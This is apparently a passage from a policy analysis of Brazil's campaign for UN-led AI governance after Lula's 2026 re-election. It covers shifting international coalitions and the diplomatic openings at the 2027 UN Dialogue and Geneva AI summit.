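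Brazil's electoral court declared Lula the winner, but Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for the result to be annulled. PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reports chaos at some polling places after officials decided at the last minute to extend voting by two hours. Lula is due to begin a new four-year term on 5 January 2027.

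In his victory speech, Lula said that Brazil had defeated foreign interference carried out through digital platforms, that it needed stronger digital regulation, and that it was nobody's backyard. The interference claim is his own, and as the winning candidate he is not the best judge of it. But it gives him a stronger personal reason to regulate platforms in his new term than he had in New Delhi.

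The president may not have the votes to pass his bills, because Brazilians also elected a conservative Congress, which he promised to work with. But he mostly controls foreign policy, so he can press the case at the UN even if Congress blocks his bills again. Bolsonaro would very probably have dropped the UN campaign, so the election result is important for it even if few laws change in Brazil.

### Coalitions that change with the subject

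Brazil lost only part of its argument in New Delhi. UN involvement had broad support once governments met somewhere India did not control the text, and national control had broad support too. Apart from rules for children, limits on big tech remained a minority cause almost everywhere.

Different countries back each position, however, and many belong to several camps at once. El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the UN Dialogue, and its vice-president, Félix Ulloa, said in his speech there that the country had just joined Pax Silica. Chile, another new member of the American pact, proposed a multilateral network of places to test AI under common rules. India belongs to BRICS, Pax Silica and the Group of 77, and also holds its own meetings.

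The Group of 77 is the best counterexample, because it has lasted since 1964 and still takes joint positions. It does this by asking for things no member opposes, such as training, technology and voluntary funds. A proposal to tax cloud companies or restrict their use of data would force members with American investment to choose between supporting it and protecting that investment, so the group would probably avoid it.

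No stable coalition supports Brazil's programme as a whole. Countries regroup depending on the subject, rather than staying together as Lula's image of sticks in a bundle assumes. He could do better by assembling a different group for each demand. Indonesia and European governments are natural partners on protecting children, and African governments on payment for data. Any member of the Group of 77 will support public compute if someone else pays for it. But this approach lets countries join the groups for easy demands and skip those for hard ones, which will always include regulating big tech.

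### Two meetings in 2027

The UN Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue's current mandate covers no later sessions, so governments will have to decide whether to continue it. Guterres, its most prominent supporter, leaves office at the end of December 2026. Renewing the mandate would be a modest goal for Brazil, but without renewal the UN would have no universal forum on AI to lead.

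Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, separately from the UN Dialogue held in the same city. The Swiss are likely to be more open than India was to mentioning the UN, whose European headquarters they host. They have also signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, so they presumably don't object to binding rules in principle. But they will want the American signature as much as India did, and the US position has not changed.

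Brazil's best chance to influence the Geneva text will come well before the leaders arrive, as the early New Delhi draft showed. If Brazil wants the text to take note of the UN's panel and Dialogue, its diplomats should send the Swiss a proposed sentence while they are still drafting, preferably co-sponsored by Indonesia and a few African countries.
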